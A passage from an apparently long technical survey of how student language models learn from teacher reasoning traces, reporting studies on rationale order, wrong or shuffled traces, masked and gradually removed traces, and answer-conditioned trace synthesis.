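| Label only | 63.1 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Rationale, then label | 67.2 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
| Label, then rationale | 70.9 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 34.6 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 69.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| Label, then 15 key tokens from the rationale | 71.3 | 74.9 | 71.3 |
| Label, then 15 words similar to the label | 63.8 | 60.0 | 59.9 |

All three students did better on all three datasets when they wrote the label before the rationale, so students can benefit from rationales on these questions without reasoning at test time. Shuffling the rationales hardly affected the label-first students, which means the benefit didn't depend on a coherent argument. But shuffling sharply lowered accuracy for students that had to write the rationale before answering. QuaRel questions have only two options, so a score of 32.9% is well below the 50%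 expected from guessing and suggests that many outputs contained no usable answer.

The last two rows show that the choice of words matters. To find the key tokens, Wadhwa and colleagues measured how strongly each token of the rationale influenced the label in a fine-tuned GPT-2. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, the key tokens included "strength" and "throw", which connect the question to the answer. Words that tend to appear in contexts similar to the label's gave almost no benefit. Words picked by human annotators helped more than those but less than the key tokens, at 67.1% on QuaRel.

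Learning to predict "strength" after the label may require the student to represent the question in a way that connects it to strength, and this representation may also help it choose the label. Wadhwa and colleagues don't establish this mechanism, but they measured how early the label emerged inside GPT-2. Among questions that every version answered correctly, label-first students usually gave the label a probability above 60% by layer 32. Rationale-first students took until about layer 39, and label-only students until layer 44.

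To test the effect of extra computation, the researchers put meaningless tokens before the label. GPT-2 improved with up to about 11 tokens and got worse with more, and it never matched the students trained on real rationales. Extra computation therefore explains some, but not all, of the benefit of rationales on these tasks.

These findings don't justify conclusions about long calculations. Choosing the bodybuilder takes one inference, which even a small network may manage in a single pass. But students trained only on answers did badly on maths problems that take several inferences.

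### Traces that end in a wrong answer

If students learn true steps from a trace, wrong traces should teach them less. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a teacher model, Qwen3-4B, answer 3,000 maths problems 16 times each. Separate students were then trained on the 22,222 responses with a correct final answer and the 25,778 with a wrong one. The teacher's reasoning mode was off, so the responses were worked solutions averaging about 1,300 tokens. Each cell below lists average accuracy before training, after training on correct solutions, and after training on wrong ones.

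| Student | Five maths tests | General, science and coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 / 26.5 / 25.9 | 17.1 / 23.5 / 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 / 42.8 / 43.2 | 27.4 / 37.3 / 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 / 39.2 / 38.0 | 23.7 / 34.7 / 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 / 29.2 / 26.7 | 25.7 / 32.2 / 31.3 |

When runs with a second loss function are included, students trained on wrong solutions kept 94.7% of the gain on maths. The pattern held with other teachers. With Gemma3-12B as the teacher, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 38.5% after training on correct solutions and 38.4% after training on wrong ones. With Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode on, the scores were 46.5% and 44.4%. The pattern also held when the same student trained on science questions instead of maths, with scores of 44.6% and 43.7% on the maths tests.

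The students hadn't simply memorized the wrong answers. When Yu and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter student on the problems it was trained on, its score had risen 21.5 points after training on wrong solutions and 23.3 points after training on correct ones.

But a solution with a wrong answer can consist almost entirely of correct steps. One training problem is to find the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004, in which nearly everything cancels, leaving 502. A wrong solution in the dataset explains the cancellation correctly but starts counting one term too late and gets 503/2. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong solutions are nearly correct in this way, and limit their conclusion to such mistakes.

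Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, also found correct answers with bad reasoning. Six of ten wrong-answer traces from one teacher had only minor problems, while four of ten correct-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a trace's final answer is a crude guide to the quality of its steps.

They also trained Gemma-2-2B on traces that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. The student then scored 8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It had scored 12% before training, and it scored 19% when trained on ordinary wrong-answer traces and 23% when trained on correct-answer ones. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target exactly, three students scored 16–21% after training on wrong traces and 34–38% after training on correct ones.

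Gemma-2-2B scored 17% after training on correct solutions written by people, and slightly higher after training on a model's wrong-answer traces. Chandra and colleagues think this is partly because model-written text is closer to what the student would write itself. When they had a model paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content, Gemma's score rose to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter student's rose from 30% to 37%. But familiar wording isn't enough, because training on thoroughly false traces made the student worse even though it could predict them about as well as the correct ones at the start of training (a loss of 0.59 against 0.57).

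### Damaged steps and disconnected steps

Li, Cao and colleagues damaged traces in more controlled ways in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They started with 4,618 correct maths records from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on altered versions. When they shuffled, replaced or deleted steps, they left the final solution and its explanation intact. The table shows the student's average accuracy on four maths tests when every training trace was altered.

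| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 54.2 |
| Original traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 |
| Trace deleted, explained solution kept | 49.5 |

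Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters but the content of individual steps hardly does. The results with shuffled traces support the claim about structure. Shuffling keeps every step, and each step is still about the right problem, but most of the benefit disappears. More than 92% of responses from the student trained on shuffled traces opened with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

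The digit experiment is weaker evidence for the second half than it looks. Traces with 70% of their digits replaced at random look absurd to a reader, but on average they still teach correct arithmetic. A random replacement matches the original one time in ten, so the right digit still appears in 37% of positions, while each of the nine wrong digits appears in only 7%. A student that learns these frequencies will still find the right digit about five times as likely as any other. Once all the digits are random, each has a 10% chance and the information is gone, which would explain why accuracy collapses between 70% and 100% replacement.

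Irrelevant traces can nevertheless work very well. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces that recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. In one version of the data, every maze came with the correct path but the trace from an unrelated maze.

Students trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes. Those trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and those trained with swapped traces, which came from other mazes, solved 83.3%. In a second experiment, the researchers trained students on cave-like mazes and tested them out of distribution, on caves from a different generator. Students trained with correct traces solved 62.1% of these, and those trained with swapped traces solved 95.4%. Correct steps can't explain the benefit of swapped traces, because the steps are for the wrong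 maze. Swapped traces still have the form of a search and give the student room to compute, but this experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Two differences may explain why borrowed steps helped in mazes but hurt in competition maths. Li and colleagues mixed steps from many different problems, so the steps in a trace did not follow from one another, whereas a swapped maze trace is a complete, orderly search of a different maze. The maze students also saw 500,000 examples and could learn from scratch to find the path without relying on the walls and distances recorded in the trace. Li and colleagues' student had already learned to use its own written steps, and 4,618 examples may have been enough to disrupt that habit without replacing it.

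Another maze experiment fits this account. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped a growing share of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share approached 100%. A student can learn to use a trace or to ignore it, but a mixture of swapped and unswapped traces makes both strategies unreliable. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pre-trained model, on the maze data, and cite similar findings by Bhambri and colleagues in question answering.

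### Whether students learn the teacher's reasoning

A student's higher scores don't show that it has learned to reason as its teacher does. The maze results show that students can gain as much or more from traces that contain no reasoning about the problem being solved. Shuffled rationales can also raise scores, though they contain no argument for the student to copy. Even training on valid traces doesn't guarantee valid reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), small models learned school maths from valid traces only, yet on the hardest problems 31.6% of their correct answers came with an invalid trace.

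Removing traces altogether can still hurt the student. The maze students needed a trace to do well, though an irrelevant one was enough, and Li and colleagues' student got worse when it trained on explained solutions alone. For pre-trained students on long maths problems, the evidence favours traces whose steps are mostly true and follow from one another, though an occasional error does little harm.

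These students seem to learn, in large part, how to use knowledge they already have. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on solutions to 444 problems that it could already solve at least seven times out of eight. It improved on other maths problems about as much as it did after training on solutions to 3,000 randomly chosen problems. The answers could have taught it very little, so the benefit must have come mainly from the written working.

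## Training on the answer while the trace is shown or gradually withdrawn

A student that benefits mainly from the written reasoning trace may not need to learn to reproduce it word for word. Developers have tried leaving the trace in the training sequence but masking it, showing it only to the teacher, and training the student to write it and then deleting it a few tokens at a time. By the end of training, the student either writes its own reasoning or answers directly.

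### A trace the student reads but does not copy

Singh and colleagues developed EKLAV for reranking search results. In the passage version, the student reads a query and one passage, reasons about them, and writes "true" if the passage is relevant or "false" if it isn't. In the table version, it reads a question and up to 20 tables and writes a ranked list. The experiments compare these training layouts:

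| Method | Prompt | Response | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-trace | Task | Trace, answer | Trace, answer |
| Answer-only | Task | Answer | Answer |
| EKLAV for passages | Task, filtered first half of trace | Second half of trace, answer | Answer |
| EKLAV for tables | Task, whole trace | Answer | Answer |
| Mask-only | Task | Trace, answer | Answer |

Suppose a teacher wrote eight sentences about whether a passage answers a query. EKLAV deletes any of the first four that give a verdict, such as "this passage is relevant", and moves the rest into the prompt as a hint. The last four stay in the response unfiltered, but the loss covers only the final answer, "true". If the chat software inserts an empty pair of reasoning tags, EKLAV excludes those from the loss too.

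As with any masked trace, gradients from the loss on "true" still flow back through the states the student computed while reading the teacher's sentences. Because the network uses the same weights at every position, these updates can also change the reasoning it later writes without a teacher. Full-trace training also has this pathway, and adds a direct loss on every trace token.

At test time, Singh and colleagues remove all the teacher's text. The student reads the query and passage, writes its own reasoning, and assigns a probability to "true", which determines the passage's rank. This is a large change from training, where the student always had the teacher's reasoning and could often find the verdict in it. In the second pass through the data, the 8-billion-parameter student's training loss fell about tenfold while its loss on held-out examples barely moved, which suggests it was memorizing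 answers by then.

EKLAV nevertheless did better than full-trace training on BRIGHT, a test of passage reranking in twelve subject areas. Scores are given out of 100 and use nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant results appear near the top of the first ten. Four students with 4 to 14 billion parameters scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher with EKLAV. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 34.2 with EKLAV and 31.5 with full-trace training. Across the 48 comparisons by student and subject, EKLAV scored higher in 41. It also needed 24–32% less training computation, because the filter shortened the records.

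Masking alone didn't produce the gain. The mask-only version of Qwen3-8B scored 30.3, below the full-trace student. Singh and colleagues attribute EKLAV's advantage to the hint. But unlike the mask-only trace, the hint is in the prompt and has no verdict sentences, and the experiment doesn't test these two differences separately. The passage results also include no answer-only student, so we can't tell from them how much the trace contributed.

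### Table reranking and unreadable answers

The table experiments do include an answer-only student. All the students started from Qwen3-8B. These are their scores on four test sets that Singh and colleagues treat as out of distribution, with the share of queries on which the full-trace student's ranking was unreadable:

| Test set | Before training | Answer-only | Full-trace | EKLAV | Unreadable, full-trace |
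|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITQA | 77.0 | 68.2 | 88.3 | 86.0 | 2.3% |
| FeTaQA | 89.6 | 91.4 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 8.3% |
| OTT-QA | 81.3 | 88.3 | 83.2 | 90.3 | 14.5% |
| OpenWikiTables | 88.7 | 92.0 | 90.3 | 93.8 | 8.6% |

Answer-only training beat full-trace training on three of the four datasets. It did so much worse on AITQA, a set of airline-industry tables with an unusual structure, that its average across all four was lower (85.0 against 87.5).

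Much of the pattern arises because an unreadable ranking scored zero. Dividing each score by the share of readable rankings gives the average over the queries where the student produced one. By that measure, the full-trace student is ahead on every set, scoring 90.3, 96.0, 97.3 and 98.8, while EKLAV, which failed on at most 2.5% of queries, scores 88.2, 92.0, 90.4 and 93.9. This probably overstates the full-trace student's performance, because the queries it failed on may have been harder than average. Still, the results are better evidence that full-trace training made the student less reliable at finishing in the right format than that it made the student worse at judging tables.

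Some of those failures may come from the 8,192-token output limit. Singh and colleagues doubled the limit for the full-trace student on four test sets closer to the training data, and the student's average rose from 66.4 to 67.9, slightly above EKLAV's 67.4. They didn't repeat this on the out-of-distribution sets, where the student failed more often.

In maths, the method usually lowered accuracy. Across 29 combinations of model and benchmark, EKLAV students wrote less reasoning in 25 and were less accurate in 23, with an average drop of 5.9 points over all 29. Singh and colleagues call this result exploratory and give only the totals. The drop fits the earlier evidence that long calculations depend more on written steps than relevance judgments do. A student learning to judge relevance may already know how to reason about it and need only a better-calibrated verdict, but one that has never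 had to produce the steps of a calculation can easily make a mistake partway through.

### What EKLAV students write

EKLAV changed the students' reasoning even though it never trained them to produce any. On 899 matched passage judgments, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 198 words when trained with EKLAV and 312 when trained on full traces. The EKLAV student typically gave its first verdict 85% of the way through its trace, compared with 37% for the full-trace student. The EKLAV student reversed a stated verdict in 5.2% of traces, and the full-trace student did so in 16.0%. Singh and colleagues suggest that the full-trace student had copied its teacher's habit of judging early and elaborating afterward. The EKLAV traces were also more formulaic, with 94% opening with the same six words.

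For tables, the researchers measured how well a trace predicts the student's top choice. They recorded how often the trace mentioned each table and how late in the trace the last mention came. They calculated the fraction of uncertainty about the choice that these two features remove, where 0 means they don't help predict the choice and 1 means they determine it.

| Qwen3-8B | Association with student's own choice | Association with correct choice |
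|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.373 | 0.140 |
| Answer-only | 0.317 | 0.097 |
| EKLAV | 0.264 | 0.100 |
| Full-trace | 0.144 | 0.049 |

Every kind of training weakened the association, and training on the teacher's reasoning weakened it most. This is a disadvantage of full-trace training for anyone who reads traces to anticipate a model's decisions. But the measure counts only mentions of tables. On the sets where Singh and colleagues report lengths, the full-trace student's outputs were 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as EKLAV's, and a long trace that keeps mentioning every table would score low even if the student relied on the trace. The comparison is also observational, since the researchers didn't alter the reasoning to see whether the choice changed.

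### A trace that only the teacher reads

The trace can also inform training without appearing in the student's input. *Masked Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati) describes a design in which a 0.5-billion-parameter student learns to produce a 4-billion-parameter teacher's solution with the help of 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of the teacher's trace. *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that uses two copies of one model, a teacher with its reasoning mode on and a student with it off.

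The teacher first solves each training problem, and the researchers discard problems it gets wrong. The student then writes its own response from the question alone. The teacher reads the question, the first part of its own earlier trace, and the student's response so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

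$$L=\sum_t\sum_v q_t(v)\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

where *q*<sub>*t*</sub>(*v*) and *p*<sub>*t*</sub>(*v*) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token *v* at position *t* of the student's response. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, that token adds 1.38 to the loss. The teacher behaves as though part of the reasoning were already done, so the student learns to behave that way too.

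The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy in percent, with the average response length in tokens in brackets. The maths students trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The graph students learned to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour.

| Share of trace hidden from student | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Graph colouring | Harder graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
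| Student before training | 86.1 (258) | 18.9 (5,552) | 29.2 (1,576) | 13.7 (1,254) |
| 0% | 93.5 (1,061) | 46.7 (12,598) | 92.3 (6,369) | 46.7 (12,439) |
| 30% | 92.7 (1,961) | 54.4 (14,673) | 95.8 (4,112) | 71.1 (9,384) |
| 70% | 92.9 (1,124) | 44.4 (13,146) | 97.5 (3,274) | 79.5 (6,906) |
| 100% | 91.4 (302) | 17.8 (1,609) | 11.5 (67) | 10.5 (66) |
| Teacher | 94.2 (2,332) | 61.1 (18,190) | 91.9 (6,185) | 45.4 (15,489) |

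In the 0% row, the teacher reads no trace, and the student learns only from the teacher's reasoning mode. This alone produced nearly all the improvement on GSM8K. On graph colouring, showing the teacher part of the trace helped further, and on harder graphs the student did far better than its teacher while writing less than half as much.

Hiding the whole trace worked on GSM8K but failed on graph colouring. Kalwar and colleagues infer that the student can't absorb all the reasoning for graph problems and still needs some intermediate tokens. The response lengths suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the GSM8K student could still calculate in its visible answer. Its 302-token response had room for a worked solution, while the graph-colouring student's 67 tokens were only enough for the list of colours.

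The result of ordinary answer-only training complicates their inference. When Kalwar and colleagues fine-tuned the same model directly on the teacher's colourings, without a trace, it got 88.7% of the ordinary graphs right in 68 tokens. So the model could learn to colour these ten-point graphs without writing any reasoning. But the skill it learned was narrow. It scored 11.4% on the harder graphs and 0% on GSM8K, where it kept writing until it ran out of tokens.

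Kalwar and colleagues attribute their method's better generalization to training on the student's own responses. But the fine-tuned students also trained for far more steps, 30,000 steps of 16 problems compared with 200 steps for the others. The training set had at most 10,000 problems, so the fine-tuned students saw each one about 48 times or more. This repetition alone could explain much of the overfitting.

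Students trained on partly hidden traces usually began their own traces abruptly. For Qwen3-8B on graph colouring, GPT-5-Mini, acting as a judge, found abrupt openings in none of the student's traces when nothing had been hidden, in 94% when 30% of the trace had been hidden, and in all of them at 50% and 70%. One trace from the 70% student opens with a string of colours and then discusses points it hasn't yet coloured. Kalwar and colleagues take this as a sign that the student has done the missing part internally. However, their examples from the 30% and 50% students get confused after a few lines and start again from the first point, as we would expect if they had merely learned to imitate the middle of a trace.

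### What the teacher's extra text contributes

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher copy usually reads a verified solution to the problem the student is attempting. The natural explanation for the student's improvement is that the teacher passes on what it knows about that problem. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* by changing what the teacher read. The teacher and student were both copies of Qwen3-4B with reasoning mode off, and the student always saw only the problem. Scores are average percent accuracy over repeated attempts.

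| What the teacher read besides the problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| Nothing ("target-only") | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| The final answer ("answer-only") | 18.7 | 17.9 |
| The full solution | 30.8 | 23.1 |
| Solutions to other maths problems | 31.5 | 30.6 |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 35.8 | 31.9 |
| The same algebra solution with an error | 36.0 | 34.9 |
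| A worked answer to 1 + 1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7 | 20.2 |

"Answer-only" here means that the teacher was shown only the answer; the student still learned from the teacher's probabilities over a whole response. Showing the teacher the answer alone wasn't enough to make it useful. But showing it a solution to a different problem worked at least as well as showing it the right one, even when the same flawed example was used throughout training. Since that teacher had never seen the solution to the student's problem, the student can't have been learning that solution from it. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a substantial worked example changes how the teacher writes maths, and that the student learns to write the same way.

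The collapse in accuracy with the target-only teacher is surprising. The teacher is a frozen copy of the untrained student, so if both read the same thing, their predictions should start almost identical, leaving the student almost nothing to learn. Some other part of the procedure, perhaps the wording of the prompts or an approximation in the loss, must be lowering accuracy, an effect that a good worked example offsets. If so, the answer-only teacher may have helped more than its score suggests, since it raised accuracy from 1.2% to 18.7% under the same procedure.

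The control results were different for Qwen3-1.7B, where the teacher had its reasoning mode on and the student didn't. Even the target-only and answer-only teachers improved the student, which agrees with the 0% row in Kalwar and colleagues' experiment. A gain from a reasoning teacher therefore doesn't show that the trace or solution in the teacher's prompt was useful. Ichihara and colleagues trained only one student per condition, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

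Kalwar and colleagues didn't try giving their teacher a trace from another problem, so their graph-colouring gains could come partly from the form of the trace, as gains seem to here and did in the maze experiments with swapped traces.

### Deleting the trace a few tokens at a time

Implicit chain of thought aims for a student that needs no written steps. Yuntian Deng and colleagues introduced the original version in 2023, in which a teacher learned to write out the steps and a student learned to match the teacher's internal states. A small GPT-2 student trained this way got 97% of four-digit multiplications right but only 10% of five-digit ones. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) replaced this method with a simpler and more effective one that has no separate teacher. The model first learns to write every step, then continues training as the steps are gradually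 removed from the data.

Long multiplication computes 12 × 34 by adding 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360 to get 408. The training data write every number backwards, because the units digit is easiest to work out first. The question becomes "2 1 × 4 3", the steps become "8 4 + 0 6 3", and the answer becomes "8 0 4".

| Stage | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
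| 2 | + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 6 | = 8 0 4 |

At stage 3, the model still writes 360 but no longer writes 48. To get 408, it has to compute the 48 in its internal states and add it to the number on the page. By stage 6 it must do the same with 360. Each stage asks for only a little more internal work than the one before. If *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>*m*</sub> are the tokens of the steps and *s* is the number removed so far, the loss is

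$$L=-\log P_\theta(y,\,z_{s+1},\dots,z_m \mid x)$$

where *x* is the question and *y* the answer. In the multiplication experiments, *s* rises by eight per epoch, which is one pass through the data.

GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) learned nine-digit multiplication this way with 99% accuracy. The same model trained directly on questions and answers scored 29% on four-digit problems, 1% on five-digit ones and 0% on nine-digit ones. By the end, both models were training on records with no steps, so the difference comes from what the first model had learned earlier. The model that wrote all its steps scored 100% on nine-digit problems but took 11 times as long to answer.

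The results on GSM8K were more mixed. Mistral 7B scored 38% after direct training, 51% after gradual removal of the reasoning steps, and 68% when it wrote the steps out. Phi-3 3.8B scored 28%, 31% and 74%, so gradual removal preserved very little of the benefit of reasoning for that model.

Training is also fragile. Each deletion changes the loss abruptly, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer's running statistics every time. They also delete one or more extra tokens about 2% of the time, so that the next stage isn't entirely new to the model. Without either precaution, accuracy on seven-digit multiplication fell to zero and didn't properly recover. Removing 16 tokens per epoch also failed, as did deleting from the end of the chain. They suspect that late steps are harder to absorb because they depend on earlier ones and leave the model only a few positions in which to compute them.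 On nine-digit problems, one run succeeded and another failed, though they differed only in their random seed.

### Why gradual removal works, and where it breaks down

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, prove that gradually removing reasoning steps can work for the hidden-parity problem, which gradient descent can't solve efficiently from answers alone. Each step gives the running parity of the relevant bits. A simplified one-layer transformer first learns to write every step. When the first step is removed, the model must compute the parity of two relevant bits directly, one of which it has already found. Each later removal adds one more bit. With 100 input bits, the model therefore searches among at most 100 candidates at a time instead of all possible subsets. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) speeds this up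 by removing steps in geometrically growing groups, so a parity of 64 bits needs six stages.

The model may get the right answers by a different and less general method. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers to keep a running total of 15 to 25 numbers, modulo a fixed number. Models that wrote every intermediate total did well on both ordinary test sequences and those with unusually skewed sums. After training that gradually removed these totals, many models still did well on ordinary sequences, but far fewer did well on skewed ones. In the two runs they followed closely, out-of-distribution accuracy fell as they deleted more of the steps.

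Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that training finds shortcuts that process many inputs in parallel. The models don't seem to carry out the steps they once wrote out silently, one per layer, since even a one-layer transformer could sometimes internalize the whole chain, and wide networks did better than deep ones with the same number of parameters. Anyone who wants to check how such a model reaches its answer has to work it out from the network itself, as researchers have since tried to do by reverse-engineering a multiplication model.

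A model that learns to answer directly may still be able to write out the steps. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained on a mixture of records with chains of every length, each with a hint giving the length, a single model could learn both to answer directly and to write the full chain on request. They tested this only on the running-total task.

Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Internalization Fails*, distilled competition maths traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B into Qwen2.5-7B and found that progressively shortening the traces gave little benefit. They point out that these traces are long and diverse. In multiplication, by contrast, every problem of a given size has the same steps in the same places, so the model can learn once what each deleted token would have been. Long traces also take many epochs to remove. At eight tokens per epoch, the 246-token chain for nine-digit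 multiplication takes 31 epochs, and a 5,000-token trace would take 625.

Heddaya and colleagues also tried keeping only the first part of each trace, but the students compensated by writing more after the reasoning ended. Of all the shortened targets, the text the teacher writes after its trace had the best balance of accuracy and length. On competition problems this text is usually a worked solution, so the student loses the trace but still learns to give its reasons in the answer.

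## Writing missing reasoning back into the data

Heddaya and colleagues could choose which part of the teacher's output to train on because DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B return their full reasoning traces. The leading American providers don't return full traces from their current models. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic explains on its developer page *Thinking* that a different model writes the summary and that recent Claude models omit it unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI and Google also typically return an answer with at most a short summary, as Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) note in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*.

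Providers hide reasoning traces partly to hinder distillation. Anthropic has also warned that people could study visible thinking to find better ways around a model's safeguards.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, but also called distillation a legitimate technique. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and distillation a common, neutral practice, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

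A developer who has a trusted answer but no reasoning trace can give the answer to a second model and have it write a trace. Developers also do this for problems their own model failed to solve, and they add teacher-written traces so that a reasoning model doesn't stop writing them.

### The cost of showing the writer the answer

The model that writes such a trace has already been given the answer. In the pen example, it can begin "This should come to £8" and then find a calculation that agrees. Every step may be correct, and a filter that checks only the final answer will keep the trace. But a student trained on it learns to write "£8" before doing any calculation, and the student won't be given the answer at test time.

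Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen3-8B maths problems under two prompts. The answer-blind prompt contained only the problem, while the answer-conditioned prompt added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. The researchers kept only traces with a correct final answer, and only the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced one. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of traces, using the same training recipe. These are the students' scores in percent, averaged over three training runs:

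| Test | Answer-blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| MATH-500, easiest level | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 89.8 | 70.9 |
| Minerva (university-level science and maths) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |

Answer-conditioning lowered scores by 16.2 points on MATH-500 and about 27 points on the AIME problems. Qwen3-8B had scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so training on the answer-blind traces barely changed its score, while training on the answer-conditioned traces lowered it substantially. A third student, trained on the reference responses in the original dataset, scored 90.8%. That dataset covered several subjects, not just these 935 problems, so this comparison is less direct.

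The answer-conditioned traces were also about 5,800 characters shorter on average. To check whether length explained the loss, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart. A student trained on these shortened traces scored 95.0%.

### Traces that state the answer early

Lee and colleagues call a trace "answer-first" if the correct answer appears in the first 20% of it. By this definition, 47.4% of the answer-conditioned traces were answer-first, compared with 26.6% of the answer-blind ones. They split the 935 problems according to whether the answer-conditioned trace was answer-first and trained a separate student on each half. They did the same with the answer-blind traces for the same problems, in case the two halves differed in difficulty. One training run gave these MATH-500 scores:

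| Training traces | 438 problems with an early answer | 497 other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-blind | 94.0 | 94.8 |
| Answer-conditioned | 64.2 | 86.2 |

Answer-conditioning lowered scores by 29.8 points in the first group and 8.6 points in the second. The extra drop from the early-answer traces averaged 16.9 points over three runs.

A further test nearly isolated the effect of stating the answer early. Lee and colleagues deleted only the line where the answer was first stated in each of the 438 traces, typically about 1.4% of the text. A student trained on these traces scored 88.8%, recovering 83% of the loss.

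This fits the earlier evidence that having to answer without written steps hurts students most on long calculations. Scores did not drop on the easiest MATH-500 problems or on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. In programming, where the "answer" shown to the writer was a reference solution, students lost about nine points on each of two tests.

The writer's instructions mattered more than whether the answer was visible. When Lee and colleagues still showed the answer but told the writer to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the student scored 90.7%. They describe this as recovering about two-thirds of the loss, though the figure calculated from their scores is nearly three quarters. Two more neutral instructions, also with the answer visible, gave scores of 93.7% and 94.3%.

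Developers often show the answer only for problems that the model couldn't solve unaided. Lee and colleagues also tested this by adding such "rescued" traces to a set of answer-blind ones. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 95.2% to 91.2%, even though the extra traces covered new problems and all ended in correct answers.

Across eight reasoning models, each trained on its own traces, the loss from answer-conditioning ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. This loss correlated at 0.96, though with only eight models, with how much more often a model stated the answer early when it could see the answer. Training on answer-blind traces could also lower scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 77.8% to 65.8% after training on its own answer-blind traces.

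### Telling the writer to hide the answer

An instruction to conceal the answer may not work as well as an instruction to derive it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how far the visible answer steers the writing:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(h_t^{\text{hidden}}-h_t^{\text{shown}}\right)$$

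where *n* is the number of tokens in the trace and *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction of token *t* from the question and the trace so far, first with the answer hidden and then with it shown. If two tokens seem equally likely without the answer and one seems certain with it, that position contributes one bit.

Telling the writer not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced how many words the trace shared with the answer. But steering by the answer rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on Peng and colleagues' normalized scale. They suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid writing it.

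Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a maths competition, fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after training on ordinary answer-conditioned traces. It fell to 35.0% when the writer had been told to hold the answer back, and to 40.0% when the writer drafted an abstract plan first. The training questions were chat queries with little competition maths, which Peng and colleagues say contributed to the drop. They trained no answer-blind student for comparison on AIME.

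The drop in performance was much smaller on open-ended questions. On ArenaHard, a test of chat responses, students scored 44.0 after training on answer-conditioned traces and 45.2 after training on responses that a strong model had reached through its own reasoning.

The weak effect of concealment seems to conflict with the 90.7% that Lee and colleagues got from their derive-first instruction. Their instruction also asked for a derivation from scratch, which may be what helped, but the two studies used different writers and different kinds of question.

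### Synthesized traces compared with no traces

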